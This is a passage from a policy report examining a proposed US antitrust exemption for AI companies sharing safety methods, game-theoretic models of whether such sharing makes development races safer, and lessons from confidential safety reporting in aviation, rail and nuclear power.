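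An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), gave officials more power. Companies planning a delay would also have had to notify the FTC, and either agency could have ended their protection by determining that they were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Companies would have struggled to rely on an exemption that an agency could cancel on its own judgement. But the July bill also dropped the FTC's role, leaving one office to oversee some of the world's most powerful companies.

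Under the July bill, the protection for exchanges doesn't permit price-fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts or the exchange of price or cost information. That provision refers only to exchanges of information and assistance. The main safeguard for joint delays is the requirement that safety be their only purpose.

### Would it cover the filter?

The bill would probably cover Company A's filter, because the filter is meant to stop people from using a chatbot to make biological weapons. The company could then share its method, code and training data, and lend engineers to a rival. The bill goes further than the FMF agreement, which lists only problems. The table compares several things Company A might do. No court has ruled on any of them, so most of the entries are predictions.

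| What the companies do | Under current law | Under S. 5105 |
|---|---|---|
| Company A warns rivals about the split-request gap | Probably legal | Protected |
| Company A gives rivals the filter and its code | Probably legal, but lawyers may hesitate | Protected if rivals use it for security |
| All five agree not to release a model without such a filter | Open to challenge as a limit on output | Protected only after notice to the Justice Department |
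| Company A shares a training method that also makes chatbots more useful | Probably legal | Protection doubtful |
| All five agree to raise prices to pay for their filters | Illegal | Illegal |

Details could create antitrust risk even in the simple cases. Engineers at Company B would want to know how much computing power the filter uses, and a judge might regard the answer as cost information. Anthropic has published such a figure for its own filter, which suggests the information isn't very sensitive. Payment is a bigger problem. If each rival paid Company A $4 million for the method, a plaintiff could argue that Company A had shared it for the money.

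The exclusive-purpose test also fits distillation poorly. Developers want to stop foreign rivals from copying their models partly because the copies take their customers, and that purpose is substantial. A court would probably be lenient because the bill names distillation as a covered risk, but companies' lawyers may not want to depend on that.

The bill doesn't cover many ordinary safety methods. It wouldn't protect an exchange of techniques for preventing racial bias, privacy leaks or harmful advice to a suicidal teenager, because none of these is a covered risk. The rule of reason would still apply to those exchanges, as it does now. The bill also deals only with antitrust law, so Meserole's question about export controls would remain open.

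### The cybersecurity precedent

The bill's sponsors modelled it on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Companies had been reluctant to tell competitors about hacking attempts because their lawyers warned them about antitrust law. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that antitrust law shouldn't be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Some uncertainty remained, and 20 months later Congress passed the act.

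Under the 2015 act, private organisations don't violate antitrust law when they exchange signs of a cyber threat or "defensive measures" for cybersecurity purposes, or help each other deal with a threat. Defensive measures are remedies, so Congress has already protected competitors who share remedies in one field. According to Just Security, the act may not have changed much about what was legal, but it made the law far clearer. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the act already covers certain exchanges between AI developers, though he recommends an explicit rule.

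Unlike the 2015 act, S. 5105 protects agreements to delay a product. Telling a competitor about a virus leaves both companies free to sell whatever they like, but a joint delay keeps a product from customers for a time. The 2015 act's success is therefore little evidence that joint delays are safe to allow.

The older act also forbids more subjects than the new bill does, including customer lists and future competitive plans. Developers trying to trace distillation may need to compare suspicious accounts, which would explain why the new bill doesn't forbid sharing customer lists. Engineers exchanging a filter have a less obvious reason to discuss their companies' future plans, and Congress could add that prohibition to the new bill without weakening the exchange.

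### The defence bill

Supporters have tried to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Representative Bob Latta proposed the June version as an amendment to that bill. On September 15, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, cited an unnamed person who said the Schiff and Banks bill was now part of the defence bill. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year.

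Neither report establishes what happened afterwards. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. The negotiated text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated December 8, and Congress had not yet passed it. The exemption was therefore not law at that point, and its reported inclusion in an earlier version didn't guarantee that it would be in the final act.

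### Cooperation without a waiver

OpenAI says it doesn't need an antitrust exemption to work with competitors on safety. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to restrain work on the most advanced systems. He wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company didn't intend to wait for one. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, disclosed that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Lehane compared this to the airline industry, where companies have long helped each other with safety.

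This seems to contradict Meserole, whose forum includes all three companies, but whether companies need a waiver depends on what they discuss. They can probably compare safety tests under current law, while a joint decision to cut off certain customers or hold back a model is much harder to defend. In Claims Journal's report of the briefing, Lehane didn't say which of these the three companies were discussing.

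Three days after Lehane's statement, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* alleges that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly. The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They have no leaked emails and rely almost entirely on executives' public statements, which they present as an offer, an acceptance and a confirmation.

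The complaint also cites Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. If that argument succeeds, a company takes a risk just by asking in public whether a plan is legal, and cautious lawyers will tell executives to stop asking.

The suit is weaker evidence about the exchange of safety methods, because the plaintiffs object to a slowdown, not to shared filters. They will also have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down, and public statements in favour of slowing down aren't an agreement. S. 5105 might not have protected such an agreement anyway, because the companies would have needed to notify the Justice Department first.

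### Cartels and outsiders

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an agreement between AI companies to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities deserves special protection. The most common answer was that it doesn't deserve a new exemption, but that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. Some thought Congress would write a clumsy rule that technology would soon make obsolete, while agencies can revise guidance more easily. One cited *Professional Engineers* and warned that if safety can excuse a loss of competition, other social goals will soon be used to excuse it too. Another preferred to regulate AI directly, arguing that major developers had shown they wouldn't control the risks themselves.

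The Chamber published anonymous excerpts without a tally, so the size of the majority is unclear. Its question also concerned slowing down, which is the part of S. 5105 that most threatens competition. An expert who opposes joint delays might accept a narrow protection for sharing filters.

Guidance describes what the federal agencies will do, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments. That weakness is clear in *Buist*, where the four consumers could still have sued in September even if the FTC had published a statement in August approving every safety discussion.

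The experts' main worry is that companies will use safety as cover for a cartel. One mentioned a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay smog controls. AI companies could easily abuse a joint delay. If five companies that each release a better model every four months to keep their customers agreed to release one every eight months instead, their subscribers would pay the same price for half as many improvements, and the companies would save the cost of the missing releases. They would save that money whether or not their safety fears were sincere, and a court would have to decide which motive mattered more.

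Swapping safety methods could make companies less inclined to invent new ones, but it carries less of this danger because each company can still release whatever it likes. Congress could therefore protect these exchanges now and treat agreements to delay releases separately, with a time limit and a public notice.

Smaller companies have a different complaint. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration objected to a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. In business, a "moat" is a barrier that protects a company from new competitors. The administration had promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation, so it evidently doesn't oppose all cooperation between them.

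Exchanges can exclude smaller companies too. If each of five members spends $10 million on a different safety method and shares it with the others, each has five methods for $10 million. A start-up outside the group would have to spend $50 million to match them. SpaceXAI isn't a member of the FMF, and neither is any start-up. S. 5105 would protect small developers as much as large ones, but it wouldn't require anyone to invite them.

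The forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, beginning with other frontier developers. Congress could go further and give antitrust protection only to groups that admit any developer that accepts their secrecy rules. That would also help the outsider's customers, who are otherwise left with the weaker filter. But each new member is another company that thieves could steal the methods from, so a group would still need the right to turn away developers with poor security.

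## Does sharing safety methods make a race between developers safer?

Companies that exchange safety methods get better safeguards, but they may then decide that it is safe to move faster. Economists and political scientists study this problem with simplified mathematical models of a race, in which competitors trade speed against care and a disaster can hurt all of them. The models can't predict how dangerous AI will be, but they help identify the conditions under which sharing would increase the risk.

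### Half the danger at twice the speed

As an invented example, suppose developers working at today's pace run a 10% risk of causing a disaster each year, and this risk rises in proportion to their speed. Sharing a safety method halves the risk at today's pace to 5%. If the developers then work 1.8 times as fast, the yearly risk is 9%, which is still lower than before the method was shared, but at 2.2 times as fast it is 11%, which is higher.

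A smaller increase in speed can cancel a smaller safety improvement. For example, a method that cuts the danger from 10% to 9% does harm if developers speed up by more than about 11%.

These are yearly risks, and the answer changes if the danger ends at some milestone. Suppose the milestone is two years away at today's pace. Developers who go 2.2 times as fast reach it in 11 months, with a total risk of about 10%, compared with nearly 20% without the method. Extra speed then does harm only if it makes each step more dangerous, for instance because companies skip tests. Most of the models assume some such trade-off between speed and safety.

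### Companies that were holding back

"Risk compensation" means responding to a safety improvement by taking more risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes how this could happen with AI. In its scenario, every company learns of a breakthrough that makes AI systems safer, and each uses it to build a more powerful system than it would otherwise have dared to. A few years later, the systems are as risky as before. The app runs a model by Robert Trager and four colleagues. Trager, a political scientist, also co-wrote several of the other models in this section.

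In that model, the effect of sharing depends on how cautious the companies already were. A careless company is already building the most powerful system it can, so sharing makes it safer without leading it to build a more powerful one. A cautious company has been limiting its system's power to reduce risk, and can respond to better safety methods by building a more powerful system. Modeling Cooperation expects this risk compensation to reduce the benefits of most safety improvements without eliminating them, as with seat belts, although competition makes the reduction larger. Overall risk can rise in the model, but only under restrictive assumptions that the announcement calls "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

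*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which risk does increase. Two rival states compete to be the first to use a powerful technology successfully. In each round, a state can wait and perhaps learn more, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it has learned enough, use a weaker version that it understands better. The weaker version is less likely to win but less likely to cause a disaster. A state that waits long enough to master the technology can use it without risk. The payoff is 0 for winning, −1 for each state if there is a disaster, and −e for losing, where e is between 0 and 1 and measures enmity, or how much each state minds the other's victory.

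In one example, e is 0.3. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, both states always use the most powerful version they have. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind waits. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and if the other state catches up, both use the weaker version. A safety improvement that cut the danger from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to stop waiting, and the overall risk would rise. Below 17%, every further improvement lowers the overall risk, because neither state is holding back.

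This result holds only when states are close to deploying the technology and the improvement makes only the powerful version safer. Bitter rivals would deploy the powerful version anyway, so safety improvements are more likely to help them. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety advance until it would substantially reduce the danger. Researchers could also improve the weaker version so that states choose it instead.

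AI companies could behave in a similar way because their safety frameworks make some releases conditional on safeguards. Suppose Company B has held back a powerful model because it lacks a good filter against biological weapons. Company A's filter wouldn't make the model more capable, but if Company A shared its method, Company B could release the model soon afterward. If the model is also good at hacking, which the filter doesn't block, the public might be worse off. Sharing the method with a company that would have released its model without a filter just makes that model safer.

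### Learning how close a rival is

A developer can explain how its safety filter works without revealing how powerful its next model will be. Models of the race represent these two disclosures differently, because a competitor that learns its position in the race may become more or less careful even if it learns nothing about safety.

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which several teams race to build an extremely powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster.

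Suppose two teams know each other's capability. Each values its own safe victory at 1, a safe victory by the other at 0.5 and a disaster at 0. Team A is ahead by 0.1. If Team A chooses a safety level of 0.6, Team B can win by choosing slightly less than 0.5, which is worth almost 0.5 to Team B. Letting Team A win is worth only 0.3, so Team B cuts its safety and Team A has to cut its own in response. Team B stops gaining from this only when Team A's safety has fallen to 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If Team A were ahead by 0.5, it could be perfectly safe and Team B would gain nothing by reducing its own safety.

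Teams that don't know each other's capability can't calculate as precisely how much safety to give up. If the teams are hostile enough, the risk rises as they learn more about their own capability and their rivals'. This is an argument for keeping capabilities secret, but not safety methods.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) shows that whether public knowledge of capabilities raises the risk depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. In *Racing to the Precipice*, even a tiny lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager keep the choice between safety and performance but let luck affect who wins. Competitors compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut their safety drastically when they learn that they are close. In a very decisive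 race, the harm from close contests outweighs the benefit from uneven ones, so public knowledge raises the risk. In a less decisive race, cutting safety adds too little to the chance of winning to justify the danger, and public knowledge makes the race safer.

The case for secrecy about capabilities may get stronger over time. Several companies now sell similar chatbots, so a small lead doesn't win the whole market. But a lead would matter more if the first company to automate AI research could pull far ahead of the others.

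An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the losers' precautions matter too, the race becomes more dangerous, because each competitor relies on the others to be careful. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggest that policymakers should then concentrate on the most capable developers, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. They also warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

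Stafford and colleagues find that a race can be more dangerous when one developer is behind than when two are evenly matched, if the one behind badly wants to win and has a reasonable chance of doing so by cutting corners. If it caught up, it could achieve the same performance more safely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports part of this finding, as its human players were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were behind. A public ranking of unreleased models could therefore make the company at the bottom more reckless.

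### Paying a rival to stay out

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines whether a leader could prevent a race by giving away some of its technology. In its model, two states decide in each round whether to pay for research, which may produce a useful discovery but may also cause an accident that hurts both. The leader can also give some of its knowledge to the laggard. The first state to make enough discoveries builds a transformative AI, which greatly benefits that state and harms the other.

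In the cooperative outcome, the lagging state does no research, and the leading state hands over one older discovery for each new one it makes, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to racing. Accidents become rarer because only one state is experimenting, and the laggard receives only technology that the leader has already tested.

Under some conditions, including a very valuable final prize, the technology deal works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one example, the leader has to be exactly two discoveries ahead. If it is one ahead, the laggard prefers to race, and if it is three or more ahead, the leader prefers to stop sharing. Offering technology can also work where offering cash doesn't. A laggard that accepts cash falls further behind until the leader has no reason to keep paying, so a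 laggard that foresees this rejects the deal at the start. For some values in the model, the technology deal holds even if one state can't check whether the other is complying.

The paper's precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons could get help with civilian nuclear power. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. But the evidence on the treaty's effect is mixed, because some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons.

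This model covers sharing capabilities, and its results don't carry over easily to safety methods. The laggard stays out of the race because it values the discoveries it gets in return, and a filter that annoys some customers would give it little reason to do so. A similar deal between companies could also count as illegal market division.

### More companies, more speed

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, examine how the number of competing firms affects the risk of catastrophe. In their analysis, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe but delays AGI. If the industry's total resources are fixed, dividing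 them among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes AGI more likely to end in catastrophe.

Once there are enough firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part. Suppose a firm that stays out has a 30% chance of losing $10 billion in a catastrophe, an expected loss of $3 billion. Joining the race raises the chance of catastrophe to 35%, but gives the firm a 20% chance of a $10 billion prize if there is no catastrophe. Its expected loss falls to $2.2 billion, so it joins.

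The study's main results cover giving each firm more resources, rather than sharing safety methods. The two are roughly comparable, because sharing saves Company B the $10 million it would have spent on inventing its own filter. In the study, extra resources always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, they can also make AGI safer, because the firms spend some of them on safety, but above a critical number of firms they make it more dangerous. This suggests that sharing is more likely to help when there are only a few developers. However, the comparison leaves out the filter's direct effect on safety, which is the main reason to share it.

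Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares improving safety with slowing the race. In an illustrative scenario, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Limiting all three to the same share of computing power for research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%. If the labs kept racing but had to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, the risk would fall only to 53.6%. The 75% is an assumption, so the comparison matters more than the figures. The comparison suggests that sharing safety methods would be a poor substitute for slowing down.

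Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published every capability finding immediately, because none could get ahead. Company A couldn't achieve this if it were the only lab publishing. In practice, labs tend to publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### Developers who watch each other

In some of these models, competitors choose their level of safety only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and can change their development speed at any time. A firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows. Both firms are safe while the more capable one stays at or below a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. If that firm goes above the threshold, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment.

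In the simplest version, the hazard above the threshold is constant. Call it h, and let g be the speed at which the threshold rises, where 1 is the firms' top speed. Let a be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and b the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. The outcome depends on h:

- If h is below (1 − g)(a − b), the firms can't sustain a safe pace.
- If h is between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, they may either race or keep to a safe pace.
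- If h is above (1 − g)a, a safe pace is sustainable, and racing at full speed whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm could gain by slowing down on its own.

Suppose a is 2, b is 1, g is 0.5 and h is 0.9. The two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so the firms could do either. A safety method that halved the hazard to 0.45 would make the safe pace unsustainable, because being above the threshold would no longer be frightening enough. A method that instead raised g to 0.75 would lower the cutoffs to 0.25 and 0.5, and the firms would have a reason to slow down. It therefore matters whether a method makes reckless development less deadly or lets firms build more capable models safely. (If the hazard starts at zero and grows with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain possible however fast safety advances.)

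Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose internal models are ahead of their released ones. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, so hiding progress for a long time can make a safe pace impossible to sustain. Revealing capability helps in this case because each firm can then check that the other is keeping to the pace.

Sharing knowledge may make a race safer if it rewards rivals for working safely. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models developers who repeatedly choose between safe work and unsafe work, which is cheaper and faster. When unsafe work is twice as fast, developers' interests conflict with the public's if ignoring safety carries a 50% to 83% chance of disaster. Starting safely and then copying a rival's last move, a standard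 way to sustain cooperation, doesn't resolve this conflict, but rewarding safe rivals can, for example by sharing knowledge or lending staff. Safe developers can also penalise unsafe ones by refusing to share with them, although penalties can slow innovation too much.

### Reporting, secrecy or selective exchange

The best support for mandatory reporting comes from modeled races in which rivals' knowledge of each other's capabilities reduces risk. But confidential reports, such as the summaries SB 53 requires on internal models, don't give rivals that knowledge. To inform rivals, the state would have to publish something about unreleased models, which could increase the risk in a very decisive race. Officials could also act on the confidential reports directly, but most models of these races don't include a regulator.

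The models most strongly support secrecy about capability when the race is close and decisive. They also give a reason to delay sharing a small safety improvement if it might persuade a cautious rival to release a dangerous AI system. They give much less support for withholding a very effective safety method, or for withholding any safety method from a rival that is already going as fast as it can.

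One advantage of selective exchange is that companies can attach conditions. A group could share its methods only with developers that accept limits on what they release, which would reward caution and reduce the risk that members respond to the added safety by moving faster. However, joint limits on releases carry much more antitrust risk than exchanging methods. The FMF agreement sets no such condition, and it covers information about both jailbreaks and any new "capability of concern". Warning others about a jailbreak reveals little about a member's position in the race, but reporting a new capability may reveal a lot.

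### When only some companies adopt the method

In the opening example, every developer used the new method. Suppose instead that five companies each contribute 2 percentage points to the 10% yearly risk, and only two of them adopt it. Those two halve their danger at any given speed but go 1.8 times as fast, so together they contribute 3.6 points. If the other three keep their current speed, they contribute 6 points and the total is 9.6%. But if they speed up by more than about 7% to keep pace, the total rises above 10%. A private exchange between two companies could therefore increase the risk even if giving the same method to all five would reduce it.

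A limit on speed would remove this problem. If a regulator held all five companies to today's pace and all of them adopted the method, the risk would fall to 5%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, and Gan expects that it won't slow the race.

None of these papers measures how much real AI companies speed up when they receive a safety method. If a narrow filter halves the danger, a company would have to more than double its speed to cancel the benefit, which seems unlikely unless the lack of a filter was the main thing delaying its release. A doubling is easier to imagine for a technique that also improves the product, such as training on human feedback.

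## Do confidential or compulsory reports teach an industry more?

Several dangerous industries have decades of experience that can help show whether real competitors learn from each other's failures, which mathematical models can't show. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood how low it could safely fly and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

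Airlines had to report crashes, but United's flight had landed safely, and its warning never reached TWA. Industries have since tried several ways of getting such warnings to competitors:

| What they report | Who reports it | Protection | Who analyses it | How competitors learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline accidents | The airline, by law | Courts can't use the investigators' report in a damages suit | A federal accident board | Published reports |
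| Aviation near misses | Pilots, controllers and others, by choice | Confidentiality, and usually no fine or suspension | NASA | Public database and newsletters |
| Rail near misses | Workers, by choice | Confidentiality, and no discipline for covered mistakes | NASA, then a team at the railroad | Public database and alerts, but seldom the remedies |
| Problems at nuclear plants | Plant owners, to their own institute | Inspection results stay private | Visiting experts | Reports to other plants |
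| Chemical companies' safety practices (1990s) | Each company, marking its own progress | No outside check | The trade association | Workshops |
| Harm to hospital patients | Staff, to the hospital, which must pass on some cases | Varies by state and type of report | Mostly the hospital | Through agencies, for the few cases they hear of |

### Crashes and near misses in aviation

An airline must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, when one of its aircraft has an accident. The board can take charge of the wreckage and demand records, and it publishes its findings. It can't fine anybody, and people suing for damages can't use its reports as evidence, so airlines and manufacturers have less to fear from helping it. A legal duty to report works well for crashes partly because nobody can hide one, whereas often only the crew knows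 about a near miss.

After the TWA crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, began asking pilots to report their own mistakes. Pilots had good reason not to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, has collected the reports instead since 1976 through its Aviation Safety Reporting System.

NASA's staff remove the names from the reports, look for patterns and publish what they learn in a database, a newsletter and research studies. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally escapes a fine or suspension, unless the violation led to an accident or involved a crime. By 2013 NASA had received more than 1.1 million reports, or about 30,000 a year, according to Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, a study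 of a similar system for railroads.

The reports are a poor source of statistics. A pilot has a strong reason to file a report if controllers saw the plane stray off course, but gains little if nobody noticed the mistake. If reports of an error become more common, pilots may be making it more often, or controllers may be catching it more often.

### Where the 83% comes from

People often cite an 83% fall in the risk of dying on a US airliner as proof that sharing safety information can save lives. They usually credit the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), in which airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA study accidents together and agree on remedies that the airlines then adopt voluntarily.

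The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* makes a more modest claim, attributing the fall from 1998 to 2008 to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". The federal car-safety regulator repeats that qualification in its account of aviation's lessons (NHTSA, 2016), but neither document separates CAST's contribution from the others.

The figure also uses a different measure from the original target. *A Stellar CAST* (Matthews, 2007) recounts that after two major crashes in 1996, a White House commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. Airlines, Boeing and the pilots' union had already formed their own team in January 1997, according to *Commercial Aviation Safety Team* (Bozin), and it later joined with the government. GAO, Congress's audit office, reports that the FAA first set the target in fatal accidents per million flight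 hours. By that measure, a crash that kills one passenger out of 100 counts as much as one that kills all 100.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) measures fatality risk in "full planeload equivalents", so an accident that kills everyone aboard counts as 1 and an accident that kills a tenth of them counts as 0.1. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) lists 65 accidents totaling 13.9, or about 0.6 a year. A single crash with no survivors adds more than an average year's total, so the size of any percentage fall depends heavily on which years the analyst compares.

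Flying was becoming safer worldwide. A passenger's risk of death per flight fell 52%, from about 1 in 1.3 million in 1988–1997 to 1 in 2.7 million in 1998–2007, according to figures from the Flight Safety Foundation. The risk had also roughly halved in each of the two previous decades. The American improvement looks steeper, but the comparison is rough because the global figures are ten-year averages.

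Better equipment explains part of the improvement. One of the main causes of deaths had been crews flying sound aircraft into the ground without realising it. AeroSafety World (2009), an industry magazine, reported that this had never happened to an aircraft with a working terrain awareness and warning system. The FAA required these systems on airliners from 2005, and CAST had also recommended them. Airlines shared what they had learned about these accidents, but they bought the warning systems from manufacturers. It is therefore hard to separate CAST's contribution from those of the FAA and the manufacturers.

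*Pilot error in air carrier mishaps* (Baker, Qiang and colleagues, 2008) covers 558 NTSB reports on American airlines from 1983 to 2002. The share of mishaps that involved pilot error fell from 42% to 25%. Pilots may have learned from each other's reports, or better cockpits may have prevented their mistakes. The overall mishap rate hardly changed, but deaths can become rarer even when lesser accidents don't.

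CAST's early work relied mainly on investigations of past accidents, which airlines had to report. The FAA and the airlines did not begin pooling confidential staff reports and flight-recorder data in one system until 2007, near the end of the period. In the dispute over AI, the 83% is therefore better evidence for compulsory investigation followed by voluntary cooperation on remedies than for pooling confidential data.

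### Railroads try the aviation method

Rail is a more direct test of confidential reporting because evaluators collected figures from before and after it began. In 2002 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) noticed that accidents caused by human error had hardly declined in a decade. Its records showed what had happened but not why, and workers had strong reasons not to explain. Under a 1908 law, an injured worker's compensation depends on how much of the injury was the railroad's fault, so each side gains by blaming the other.

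The FRA's answer was the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), which works like this:

1. A worker reports a mistake or a dangerous condition to an outside federal agency. This was originally the Bureau of Transportation Statistics and is now NASA.
2. The agency calls the worker for more detail, removes anything that would identify them and sends the report to a review team at the railroad.
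3. The team, made up of workers, managers and an FRA inspector, looks for causes and proposes remedies.
4. Senior managers decide which remedies to adopt.

The railroad promises not to discipline workers for mistakes the agreement covers. The FRA waives rules that would otherwise require the railroad to take away a train driver's certificate for some of those mistakes.

Ranney and colleagues followed the first four sites for five years each. Two belonged to freight railroads and two to passenger railroads. The evaluators kept the sites' names confidential.

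| Site | Measure | Before, or in months of low use | After, or in months of high use | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human-error derailments per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 | 2.87 | −41% |
| 2 | Derailments per month at switches damaged by an earlier train | 0.80 | 0.56 | −30% |
| 3 | Derailments per month in the yard | 3.2 | 2.6 | −20%, not statistically significant |
| 4 | Human-error derailments per year | 3.8 | 2.2 | −41%, but −39% at comparison locations |

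At a comparison site on the same railroad as Site 1, the rate rose from 2.15 to 2.35, which makes Site 1's improvement more convincing. But Site 1 began with more than twice the comparison site's rate, so it may have had easier improvements to make.

Site 2's staff explained how the reports could prevent derailments. A train that goes through a switch set the wrong way damages the switch. Crews used to try to repair it themselves to avoid punishment, and the next train sometimes derailed. When they could report the damage without fear of punishment, managers had the switch fixed immediately. After about three years of the programme, Site 1 recorded more than eight times as many incidents of this general type, almost certainly because workers had stopped hiding them. A company or regulator that judged safety by the number of reports would have thought the site was becoming much more dangerous.

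The Site 2 figures need more caution. The evaluators compared months in which workers reported at least one damaged switch with all other months, including nearly four years before the programme. They chose that comparison after interviews with staff and used different measures at different sites, so they had several chances to find an improvement. They did adjust for snowfall, which would have made the later years look worse. Injuries at Site 2 also fell by 18% during periods when the team was active.

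Site 4 had more than three times as many reports per eligible worker as any other site, but the programme had no visible effect there. Some workers apparently filed reports to escape discipline and left out the details that would have helped others. Workers' representatives also took no part in carrying out the remedies. At Site 4, the share of workers willing to report fell from 82% to 62%, while at Sites 1 and 2 it rose from about half to 83%.

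### Why the lessons stayed local

Site 1 had the best results but later left the programme. Its managers didn't trust the plan to put its reports in NASA's national database, even with the names removed. The railroad that had apparently gained the most from confidential reports was therefore unwilling to share them with the rest of the industry. Site 4, the only other freight site, also left, after failing to agree with the national unions on whether every member of a crew should have to report.

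The programme grew slowly. GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022) counted 23 participants among nearly 800 American railroads. A broader evaluation, *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024), found lower accident rates at participating railroads only "in some cases". The difference wasn't consistent over time, and the evaluation couldn't rule out other explanations.

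Multer and colleagues also found that, of 232 remedies the railroads had recorded, 43.5% were administrative, such as a memo or a changed procedure, and 15.5% were engineering changes. Only one railroad had a formal way of tracking whether the remedies were carried out or worked. Railroads met to discuss the programme, but they talked mostly about how to run it. However, one railroad invented a training course in which workers act out reported incidents, and others adopted it with the FRA's help.

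All the largest freight railroads promised in March 2023 to join the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes one company's trial at three terminals. Workers doubted that their reports would stay confidential, and the trial's planned 12-month length may have added to their doubts, because the company had dropped earlier safety schemes after a year. Each terminal had its own review team. One team traced a safety problem to outdated terminology and corrected it locally. When asked, its members agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but they hadn't proposed correcting it there. A lesson that doesn't reach other terminals of the same railroad is even less likely to reach a competitor.

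### Nuclear plants that insure each other

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an inspection body that American nuclear companies founded after Three Mile Island, has a better reputation for spreading lessons. Claims Journal (2010) described it as a little-known watchdog that focuses on "sharing safety know-how and peer criticism". NEI Nuclear Notes (2011), an industry blog, quotes an official description of a typical inspection: two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing and reviewing the report.

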